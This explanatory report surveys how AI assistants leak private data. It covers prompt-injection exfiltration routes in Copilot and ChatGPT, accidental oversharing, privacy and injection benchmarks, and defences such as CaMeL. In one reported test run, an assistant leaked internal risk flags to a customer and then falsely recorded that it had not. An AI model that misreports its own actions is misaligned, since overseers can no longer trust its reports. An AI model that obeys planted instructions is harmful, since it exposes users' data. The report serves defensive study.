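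TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI closed the path and that Check Point warned of similar risks on other AI platforms. Persuasion got the assistant to collect the data, but the data could reach another customer only because of an ordinary isolation failure in the shared service, which OpenAI could repair without changing the model. TechRadar is therefore only half right when it explains Check Point's name for the attack, "coerced insider", by saying that the attack relied on persuading the agent rather than on abusing a vulnerability.

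The case also complicates Willison's third condition, that the assistant can communicate with the outside. Another OpenAI customer is an outsider to the victim, so a container can meet this condition without internet access, though an engineer might reasonably have thought otherwise. The employer would have seen nothing, because the data moved between two containers on OpenAI's systems and came out in the attacker's own account.

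The main cases are below, along with Microsoft's and OpenAI's fixes. The section on the limits of what an assistant can do with private data covers the design question of how far a company should restrict these abilities in advance.

| Exit route | Product and case | Year | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image address loaded by the user's browser | Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | 2025 | Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025 |
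| Web request from the provider's servers | ChatGPT Deep Research, ShadowLeak | 2025 | OpenAI fixed it before publication in September 2025 |
| Hidden path from the code container to the internet | ChatGPT, Check Point's first finding | 2026 | OpenAI completed the fix on 20 February 2026 |
| Code sandbox with a direct connection to an outside server | Microsoft 365 Copilot, ReLeak (CVE-2026-78501) | 2026 | Microsoft fixed it on 17 September 2026 |
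| Generated file processed by background services | Microsoft 365 Copilot, ReLeak (CVE-2026-124132) | 2026 | Microsoft fixed it on 11 November 2026 |
| Image address fetched by Bing | Microsoft 365 Copilot, ReLeak (CVE-2026-124115) | 2026 | Microsoft fixed it on 15 November 2026 |
| Internal service shared by different customers' containers | ChatGPT, Check Point's second finding | 2026 | OpenAI closed the path |

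## Leaks that happen without an attacker

An assistant can show an employee a colleague's salary even if nobody has planted an instruction telling it to. The data may never leave the company, so blocking every route to an attacker's server would not prevent the leak. Such leaks come from faulty software, careless permissions, or the assistant's poor judgement.

### Files anyone could open but nobody could find

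Oversharing means that more people can open a file than need to. Suppose a personnel manager once saved a salary spreadsheet in a company-wide folder that has since been forgotten. This may do no harm for years, because to misuse the file, an employee would have to find it among thousands of folders and guess that "Q3 final v2" contained salaries.

American lawyers call this kind of protection "practical obscurity", after a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court treated records scattered across courthouses as more private than the same records gathered in one computer file. An assistant's search largely removes that protection because it can match the meaning of a question as well as its words. Someone who asks how their pay compares with the rest of the team's may get an answer drawn from the spreadsheet without having known it existed.

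The employee did nothing wrong, and Copilot respected the permissions exactly. But Copilot raised the chance that a colleague reads the file from tiny to considerable, and the people listed in it will care more about that than about whose mistake it was. Microsoft could fairly reply that the manager exposed the file years before the customer bought Copilot. Only the customer can fix the problem, by restricting who can open which files.

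Assistants may also widen access themselves. *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments* (Gibson, 2026) reports a claim by the security company Mimecast that approved agents duplicate passwords and other credentials as they pass data between workplace tools. Mimecast sells protection for such tools, so its claim alone doesn't establish how common this is.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

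Microsoft lets its customers keep sensitive material from Copilot even when the user can open it. An employee classifies an email as "Confidential" with a sensitivity label, and a separate data loss prevention policy sets out what software may do with it. TechInformed notes that such policies can use labels as conditions. With the Copilot version, an administrator can exclude every email or document with that label.

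Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of the working version. The author sent a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. (Even this answer reveals that the message exists.)

In early 2026 the block failed for two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Microsoft said in an advisory on 3 February that a "code issue" had let Copilot pick up labelled messages in them. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar pointed out in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* that sent messages presumably contain whole threads, including what other people wrote.

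According to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, customers began reporting the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. The rollout was still under way on 10 February, so the fault lasted at least two weeks for some customers and about three for others, and it may have begun before anyone noticed.

*Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports Microsoft's defence that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. This is probably right, though incomplete. Sent Items and Drafts belong to the user, who wrote most of what is in them, so many of the summaries were not leaks in the sense of private data reaching the wrong person.

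The companies that set the policy, however, had decided that Copilot should not process this material at all. Once a confidential email is in the assistant's context, a sentence from it can end up in a draft to someone else, and EchoLeak had already shown that an attacker could take anything in the context. The fault removed a safeguard, which is less serious than sending the emails to strangers but is still a failure of the product.

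### Features that publish more than people expect

In 2025, ChatGPT users could create a public link to a conversation, and the sharing window had a checkbox that let search engines find the conversation. Some people who ticked it seem not to have understood what it did. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google's results included thousands of shared conversations, some of them about health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, said the option had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

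The language model played no part in that leak, and the feature worked as labeled. But people share a link with one friend far more often than they publish a private conversation, and the design separated the two by only one checkbox.

The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (November 2026) reported a similar problem caused by a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code asks before it runs a command. If the programmer chooses not to be asked again, it saves the approved command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Some programmers then published the file on GitHub with the rest of their project.

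The security company Apiiro searched GitHub in the first days of November and found 104,185 public copies of this file. About 1 in 100 of them (1,122) contained a real secret, according to Reed (2026) in *SecBlog Weekly 011*. Including older versions and related files, Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 projects. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. Apiiro identified the secrets by their format and an AI reviewer's judgement and did not test them, but one organisation confirmed that its key still worked.

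### Contextual integrity, or why the dentist doesn't need to know

Engineers can fix a settings file more easily than an assistant that reads only what it is allowed to read, writes only to the person its user named, and still reveals too much.

The usual framework for judging such cases is contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that sharing information breaches privacy only when it violates the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

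To judge a flow of information, one has to know who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what terms it was shared. Nissenbaum calls the terms of sharing the "transmission principle". For example, a patient's terms might be that the doctor keeps the diagnosis confidential.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a dental appointment for next week. The assistant checks the calendar, finds a divorce mediation on Thursday afternoon, and writes to tell the practice that the user can't come then because of the divorce. The sender is the assistant, acting for the user, and the recipient is a receptionist. The information is about the user's marriage, so its subjects include both the user and the spouse. As for the terms, the user put the entry in a private calendar only to keep the afternoon free.

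The assistant broke no access rule, since the user had connected the calendar and asked for the email. Changing any one of the five parts could make the message acceptable. It could go to the user's solicitor, for example, or tell the receptionist only that the user is unavailable on Thursday afternoon. If the user had dental insurance through the spouse and asked the assistant to explain why the policy had changed, the divorce would belong in an email to the same receptionist. A filter that blocked the word "divorce" would wrongly block that email.

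Contextual integrity is a guide to what to look at, but it doesn't include the norms, and people disagree about those. Some people, for example, would willingly tell a receptionist everything. Researchers measuring this kind of leak therefore have to decide first what counts as one, and their decisions affect the rates they report.

### Knowing the rule and leaking anyway

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models of the time that could explain why a divorce is private would also leave it out of an email. The researchers collected 493 situations in which sharing information would violate a privacy norm, drawing on American privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups, and suggestions from paid participants. They expanded each into a short story and then into a record of an assistant at work, with simulated emails and calendar entries. In one, John asks for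 help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about a new job.

Each model took two tests. In one, it judged whether sharing the private information would be acceptable. In the other, it wrote the final email or message, and another model checked whether the text contained the private information. The checking model agreed with human judges 92% of the time. GPT-4 answered about 98% of the questions correctly but leaked private information in 26% of the cases. Claude 3 Sonnet answered nearly all of them correctly but leaked in 38%.

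The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. The right answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100% without understanding any of the questions. Each question also pointed to the sensitive fact, whereas a model writing an email has to notice it unprompted. This second difference is a good reason to test what assistants do rather than what they say, since users don't stop before each email to ask whether it respects a norm.

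*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) reached the same conclusion about assistants that carry out tasks on websites. It tests for data minimisation, the principle that an assistant should use a sensitive fact only if the task requires it. This standard is simpler than contextual integrity and easier to score. Assistants built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all tended to use private information they didn't need.

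Newer assistants can still disclose information they have identified as confidential. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published Baek, Noh and colleagues' *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which tested three unnamed models on 12 routine office and personal tasks. In one run, an assistant handling a refund noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about the internal risk flags on the account. It then sent the customer a message listing the flags and afterwards recorded that it had not revealed them.

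### How often current assistants leak

Each institute ran every task ten times with each model, using software it had built separately. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. These figures don't measure leaks alone, because a run also failed if the assistant forgot an attachment. Between about 37% and 100% of runs were safe, whether or not they were correct.

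The 100% came from a model that broke no safety rule in 60 runs of the Singapore-designed tasks, though it completed only 35 of those runs fully correctly. Models can evidently handle private data well, at least on some tasks. It is less clear whether doing so makes them less useful. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace assistants, the models that passed on more of the information a task needed also tended to pass on more that it didn't need, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. Violation rates in that test ran from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3, both now old models.

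The largest recent test suggests that an assistant can be good at completing tasks and still be bad at protecting private information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 936 tasks to 12 assistants in a simulated workplace with Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and eight other services. All 12 completed more than 93% of the tasks, but their leak rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Over five attempts at each task, even Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once in 46% of the tasks.

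Guo and colleagues first tried each task on another assistant, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept only the tasks on which it leaked. They also worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a briefing that a reader could follow without any other document. These figures therefore do not mean that the best assistant leaks in a third of ordinary requests. Comparing assistants is more useful than looking at any single rate, although choosing tasks by one model's mistakes may put models that make similar mistakes at a disadvantage.

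On average, when the assistants should have withheld information, they disclosed credit card details 17% of the time, American social security numbers 29%, booking details 77% and personal preferences 85%. Developers seem to have taught models that certain types of data are secret, but the type of data is only one of Nissenbaum's five parts. The divorce in the calendar looks much more like a booking than a card number, so assistants may be more likely to leak it.

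People may disagree about whether a preference is private at all, so Guo and colleagues kept a fact on the protected list only if a model judged that it should stay private in each of three roles, ranging from a privacy purist to someone relaxed about sharing. This is not the same as asking three people, but the filter should have removed the most debatable cases.

How often a model leaks also depends on the software it runs in. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, another agent program, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code. *Got a Secret?* found that assistants in its 2026 experiments became more likely to disclose private facts after seeing other assistants do so. A developer who tests a model alone may therefore misjudge how it will behave in a product.

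Telling the model to protect privacy has had mixed results. It lowered GPT-4's leak rate in PrivacyLens by only about two percentage points and slightly raised Llama 3 70B's. Zharmagambetov, however, found that a prompt reduced leaks on websites. Training looks more promising. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small set of invented cases and substantially cut improper disclosure without making the model worse at its tasks.

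### Passwords and screenshots

Most published cases outside the laboratory involve coding assistants, probably because their mistakes end up in public places where researchers can count them. In September 2026, Markovic reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that these assistants had posted images from more than 300 organisations, some showing billing records. Researchers at Glow found the images in public code reviews, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). A picture of a billing page may well help a colleague review a change to the page, but on a public site anyone can see it.

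The coding assistant that exposed live passwords after failing to find a configuration file made a different mistake by collecting far more than a code review required. Udinmwen adds that the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and that the leak included access tokens for a personnel system.

TechRadar files that story under NordLayer, a company that sells a product called AI Scout. Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) describes AI Scout as a way for employers to monitor their staff's AI tools and prompts. NordLayer benefits when employers worry about such leaks, so the story is better as an example than as evidence of how often they happen. The headline emphasizes the assistant's "confession", but the refund assistant falsely reported the opposite, which is a reason not to rely much on what a model writes about its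 own conduct, whether it admits a leak or denies one.

### Whether a leak without an attacker is a vulnerability

Security engineers generally use "vulnerability" for a weakness that someone can exploit. The Copilot email fault fits this definition reasonably well, even though nobody is known to have exploited it, because a safeguard failed and Microsoft could correct the code. The Claude Code settings file also fits reasonably well. Oversharing fits less well because the weakness is in the customer's permissions and Microsoft has nothing to patch.

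The dentist email that mentions a divorce is the hardest of these leaks to treat as a security vulnerability, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can rewrite the assistant's instructions or retrain the model, but either change only makes the leak less likely. A tester who then sees ten emails without the leak can't conclude that the eleventh won't have it.

McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, suggests treating such assistants as insiders instead. McDaniel notes that the American agencies CISA and NIST, and the research centre CERT, define an insider threat by a person's access, not their intentions. An employee who emails the wrong attachment counts, and an assistant with the same access could count too. McDaniel writes for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords, but the comparison is sensible. Employers train people, check their work,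 and limit what they can reach, without expecting a fix like a software patch.

But a lapse of judgement can also become a weakness that outsiders exploit. In one of the Singapore tasks, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and then demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the assistant was not allowed to give. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models handled the delivery query perfectly every time but always broke at least one safety rule. The customer used no hidden instructions or technical tricks, so anyone who learned that a company's assistant behaved this way could get its suppliers' prices by asking firmly.

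It therefore seems right to call a leak a vulnerability when an outsider can reliably cause it, even just by asking. Whether a company's reward program would pay for the report is a separate question. Leaks like the dentist email are better described by an error rate. A developer can measure how often its assistant mentions a divorce to a receptionist and publish the figure with each new version, though it can't truthfully promise that this will never happen again.

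## How often assistants obey hidden instructions

A rate also best describes how easily planted instructions mislead an assistant. To measure it, researchers give the assistant ordinary tasks, plant instructions in the material it will read, and count how often it follows those instructions and how often it still completes the user's task. They need the second count because an assistant that refused to open any email would never obey instructions planted in one, but it also couldn't do tasks that require reading email.

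### AgentDojo's simulated office

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings for such tests: a Slack workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with email, a calendar and stored files. The researchers wrote 97 tasks that a user might set and 27 goals that an attacker might have, then paired every task with every goal in the same setting. The office's 40 tasks and 6 goals make 240 of the 629 pairs.

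In one pair, the user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May and for a summary of them. The attacker wants the assistant to email the user's Facebook security code to an outside address, and has planted an instruction in something the assistant will read. When the assistant finishes, a short program compares the simulated mailbox and calendar with their earlier state, and checks whether the assistant gave the user a correct summary and whether it sent the code. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model for this check because text that misled the assistant might mislead that model too.

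The 2024 scores are out of date. Models at the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without hidden instructions. Attackers reached their goal in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing assistants, and in 8% once the researchers added a separate attack detector. For most models, the share of user tasks completed fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models that followed a planted instruction often failed to carry it out correctly. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model lacks ability rather than that it resists attacks, which is another reason to report both counts.

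Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it later had more than 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers. But a good score is weaker evidence than it was in 2024, because the test is well known and developers have had two years to train against similar attacks.

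A newer test, AgentDyn, includes third-party instructions that the assistant should follow. This makes it more like office work, as in the earlier request to "deal with Dana's email". *StepGuard* (2026) used AgentDyn to check whether a filter could stop attacks without blocking useful work.

### A contest to fool an email assistant

Microsoft and several partners held a public contest, with cash prizes, for writing the attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025.

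Each submission was an email to a simulated user, who then asked the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of the ten latest messages. The submission succeeded if the assistant sent an email that the user had not requested. At the hardest level, that email also had to leak a profit forecast from another message in the mailbox. Participants never saw the assistant's answers, but they knew which defences they faced, got feedback on every submission, and were not penalised for failing.

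Of about 208,000 distinct texts submitted, roughly 29,000 (14%) got the assistant to send the email, and about 3,000 (1.4%) did so without the defences catching them. These percentages depend as much on the participants' skill as on the assistant, since a beginner's first attempt counts the same as an expert's hundredth. The contest also used two small models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, that are now well out of date.

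The organisers later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 47% against GPT-5 mini. The organisers also had a model write 500 new attacks based on what had worked before. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against the larger GPT-5.2.

### Training and filters

Developers can defend against planted instructions by training the model on examples until it usually ignores them. They can also add a filter, a separate program that inspects what the model reads or what it is about to do.

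Google trained Gemini to resist hidden instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests a scenario in which a user asks Gemini to summarise unread emails, and one of the emails tries to make Gemini forward private information. The simulated attacker had to write that email without knowing what the private information would be. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini produced a working command that would send the information out.

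The team attacked Gemini 2.0 in this way and used the lessons to train Gemini 2.5. They concluded that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other work, which many researchers had doubted. But they also call training "clearly not sufficient" by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack in advance. (They tested the models alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.)

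Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist planted instructions, failed less than 5% of the time on earlier tests but 32% of the time on attacks replayed from the contest. Tests in which the attacker adapts to a defence generally find higher failure rates than tests with a fixed list of attacks.

In the contest, filters that classified the text of an email caught only 60% to 68% of attacks, since a hostile email can look much like a colleague's request. A language model asked to judge each email caught 99.4%, and participants needed five to six times as many attempts to get past it. Combining defences significantly reduced successful attacks, perhaps partly because the emails the filters missed were also much less likely to make the assistant follow their instructions.

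A filter also has to let ordinary mail through. The organisers had set their classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless messages in calibration. Even at that rate, an employee who receives 100 emails a day could see four false alarms daily, and would probably soon start ignoring the warnings.

### What the system cards report

Developers now publish how often attacks succeed in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. VentureBeat reported that, in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding test, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

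If each attempt on the screen test had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have had about a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. The actual success rate was much lower even after 200 attempts, which means that almost all attacks failed in some scenarios while others were breached quickly. The two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's current screen test has 14, so the safeguards probably protected three more scenarios.

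Anthropic gave more detail in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection filters | With injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 scenarios |
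| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 scenarios |

The filters stopped about four-fifths of the successful coding attacks, but they protected only two more scenarios against the stronger attacker. They also helped some models much less than others. The stronger attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%.

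In the browsing test, Anthropic combined a filter on incoming text with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. That result is still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 3% of scenarios. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against this pair of filters.

The high coding figures come from requests that Fable 5.1 passed to an older model. Fable 5.1 has other filters that look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology and send some of them to that model. Against the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups of requests may differ in other ways, since a filter sorted them, but the filters seem to have weakened the protection against hidden instructions.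 Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

Anthropic argues that its automated attackers have advantages over real ones because they practise on the same scenarios used in the test and get many tries. Real attackers don't usually know how their target has set up an assistant, and repeated attempts may give them away. The argument is fair for a company's custom-built coding agent but less so for a mass-market product like Copilot, since anyone can buy a subscription and practise on their own mailbox.

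Anthropic's card compares companies' models using results from Gray Swan, a security company that built a benchmark with British and American government institutes. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks taken from public contests. Attackers got Fable 5.1 to obey 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The rate at 15 attempts was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the other companies' models, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

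Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison and benefits from it. Anthropic's models ran without filters for planted instructions but with their other filters on, while the rivals' models ran on their public services with whatever safeguards those include. The gap is large enough that the ranking is probably right, but the tests don't establish that Gemini is exactly nine times as vulnerable.

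The benchmark's results by type of task are more relevant to an assistant that reads email. At 15 attempts, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used tools. Most assistants access email through tools, so the best models now seem to resist attacks well in the setting that matters most for private email, at least when the attacks are known.

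OpenAI's figures are averages over individual attempts, so they can't be compared with the 15-attempt figures. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that direct attacks, in which the user supplies the hostile text, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another model in the same family. In October, OpenAI reported that indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time against GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

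The fall from 3.77% to 2.87% suggests modest progress, if OpenAI kept the test the same. The gap between direct and indirect attacks matters more, because an attacker needs the indirect kind to steal someone else's mail. TechRepublic cautions that these percentages do not measure the chance of a real breach.

All these figures are for models at least one release behind the latest. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

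### From a percentage to a number of mailboxes

If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 people whose assistants will read it, and the attack works 1% of the time, the expected number of leaks is 100. At a success rate of 0.1%, it is still 10. The attacker doesn't need to choose the victims or know anything about them, and the emails that fail cost almost nothing to send.

At this rate, even an organisation with only 100 mailboxes has about a 63% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that each mailbox leaks independently, which is too simple when they all use the same model and filter. An email that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again, so one attack may produce no leaks and the next may produce thousands, even though the average stays the same.

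The 1% also has to cover every step the attack needs to succeed. The tests above mostly ensure that the model reads the planted text, but a real assistant may never retrieve it, and the attacker still needs a way to get the data out. Designs such as CaMeL, covered in the next section, are meant to limit the damage when a model obeys.

An attack that works 1% of the time would also fall far short of the 50% success rate that OpenAI's reward program requires. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it doesn't reflect how much harm an attack can do.

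### What criminals have tried

According to Mascellino, the phishing emails that Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026 had a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a stolen login. If the recipient ignored it, hidden instructions could make their assistant summarize the email as legitimate or urgent, which might persuade them to open it.

The assistant was used in this attack to make the email seem trustworthy, and the theft itself would have happened by ordinary means. Barracuda also described an invoice email that instructed an assistant to add a false urgent task changing a supplier's payment details, which was also meant to mislead an employee through a summary. Barracuda warned that such instructions could also tell an assistant to leak data, but Mascellino's article reports no confirmed case of this. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

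Five days later, the security company Malwarebytes published a similar warning, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026). *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in July Barracuda identified a larger campaign, with more than a million phishing emails written to mislead AI-based email security. Those emails were meant to get past a spam filter, so they are not evidence of attacks on assistants, but they show that criminals can mass-produce text meant to mislead AI systems.

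Criminals have tried to steer assistants, but these reports do not confirm that anyone has stolen a mailbox's contents this way. The researchers who found EchoLeak and ReLeak knew of no victims either. Criminals may have little need for the method while ordinary phishing still works. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed, since several of the known routes left traces only on the provider's servers.

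## Limiting what an assistant can do with private data

Developers can also assume that a model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and restrict what it can do when that happens. They can program the software that carries out the model's requests to refuse certain ones, whatever the model writes. Training and filters only make theft less likely. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls detecting 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in security.

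Most such limits remove one of Willison's three conditions for theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the conditions into a design rule under which an assistant should have no more than two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An assistant that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The third property is broader than Willison's equivalent, so the rule also covers an assistant that can delete files but can't send them anywhere.

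Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. To comply, Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data (for example, in a test environment), or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. An email assistant without private data isn't much use, so in practice developers have to restrict either which emails it reads or which it sends.

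### Less data and fewer strangers

Narrow permissions reduce the private data an assistant can reach. An employer might let an assistant read the calendar but not the mailbox, or read files but not share them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Narrow permissions also prevent the assistant from answering some questions, such as those that depend on a contract it isn't allowed to open. And an attacker can still steal whatever the assistant can reach. For example, an employee who wants a summary of the week's mail has to grant access to the mail, including any password-reset links in it.

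Developers can keep outside content away from sessions that hold private data. Meta gives the example of a research assistant that browses the web in an isolated browser where the user isn't logged in to anything, which leaves little private data to steal. Meta also allows a session to start on the web and then move to internal systems, if the software turns off outside communication before the move and keeps it off.

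Separate sessions make some ordinary work awkward. Answering a supplier's question about the budget requires both the supplier's email and the company's figures, so the employee would have to copy facts from one session to the other. The separation also depends on knowing which content comes from outside. Meta suggests close friends as trustworthy senders for Email-Bot, but friends forward other people's messages, and criminals sometimes take over friends' accounts.

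### Closing the ways out

Blocking the automatic loading of images and links closes the route that EchoLeak used to send data out. The software around the assistant can refuse to load pictures from unknown servers or to open web addresses the model has written. Meta recommends that a travel assistant open only addresses returned by trusted sources, since an address that existed before the model saw the private data can't contain any of it. The user loses some pictures and working links. The defense can still fail if a service on the approved list passes the data on, as Bing did in ReLeak.

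OpenAI offers a stricter version in ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, announced on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). In this mode ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, according to *How OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk Labels Change ChatGPT Security*, so reading a page sends no live request to anyone's server. The setting also disables or limits some useful features, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

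OpenAI first aimed Lockdown Mode at higher-risk users, and in June began offering it on personal accounts, including free ones (Chowdhry, 2026, *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*). The mode is optional, so it protects only people who know about it and are willing to accept its restrictions.

A closed code sandbox prevents programs that the assistant writes from sending data out. This is a minor inconvenience for someone who wants spreadsheet columns totalled, and a larger one for someone whose program needs live data. The sandbox must be fully closed, however, and researchers got data out of both Microsoft's and OpenAI's. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that even a sound sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of permitted functions. If the assistant is allowed to send email, a planted instruction can get it to email private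 data.

### Asking the user first

With a confirmation prompt, an assistant can still send data out, but only after a person approves. Users lose no features, only time and attention, which probably explains why so many products rely on these prompts. For example, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat can read material in Microsoft's code editor without approval but needs approval for its other tools, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

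People who see many prompts start approving them by habit, which researchers call confirmation fatigue. Experts can be fooled too. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged. Meta says a design can follow its rule and still fail, for example because of a user "blindly confirming" a warning.

A user who is asked only whether to create a calendar event has little to judge by, since the event in the Miggo attack would have looked routine. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests showing where untrusted material came from and who would gain access to the data. The software must track both to show them.

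### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. A planning model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from outside. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, adds tags that record where each piece of data came from. These tags, called capabilities, are loosely related to the tokens that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy.

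Willison explains CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Before anything opens the email, the planning model writes the whole plan, a short program in a restricted form of Python, from the request and a description of the available tools. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.

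Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the plan line by line. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record the data's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). It gives the email to the quarantined model, which must answer in the form of an email address.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, it may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for forwarding email, and the planning model never receives the instruction. The attacker's best remaining option is to get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

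Willison's original design had no defence against a false address. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email. Before running the sending tool, it applies a policy, a small function that allows or denies the action after examining the tool, its inputs and their tags. In Willison's example, the policy permits mail only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is already trusted under the user's policies, the reminder goes out immediately. Otherwise, the interpreter can prompt the user.

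Under the same policy, the budget summary can go to Dana without a confirmation prompt if the employee supplied Dana's address. A hostile email might still distort the summary, but it couldn't change who receives it. The product meets all three of Willison's conditions, but the model that reads untrusted content can't communicate externally.

The design could also keep the user's mail private from the company that runs the planning model. The quarantined model's job is simpler, so a small model on the user's own device might do it.

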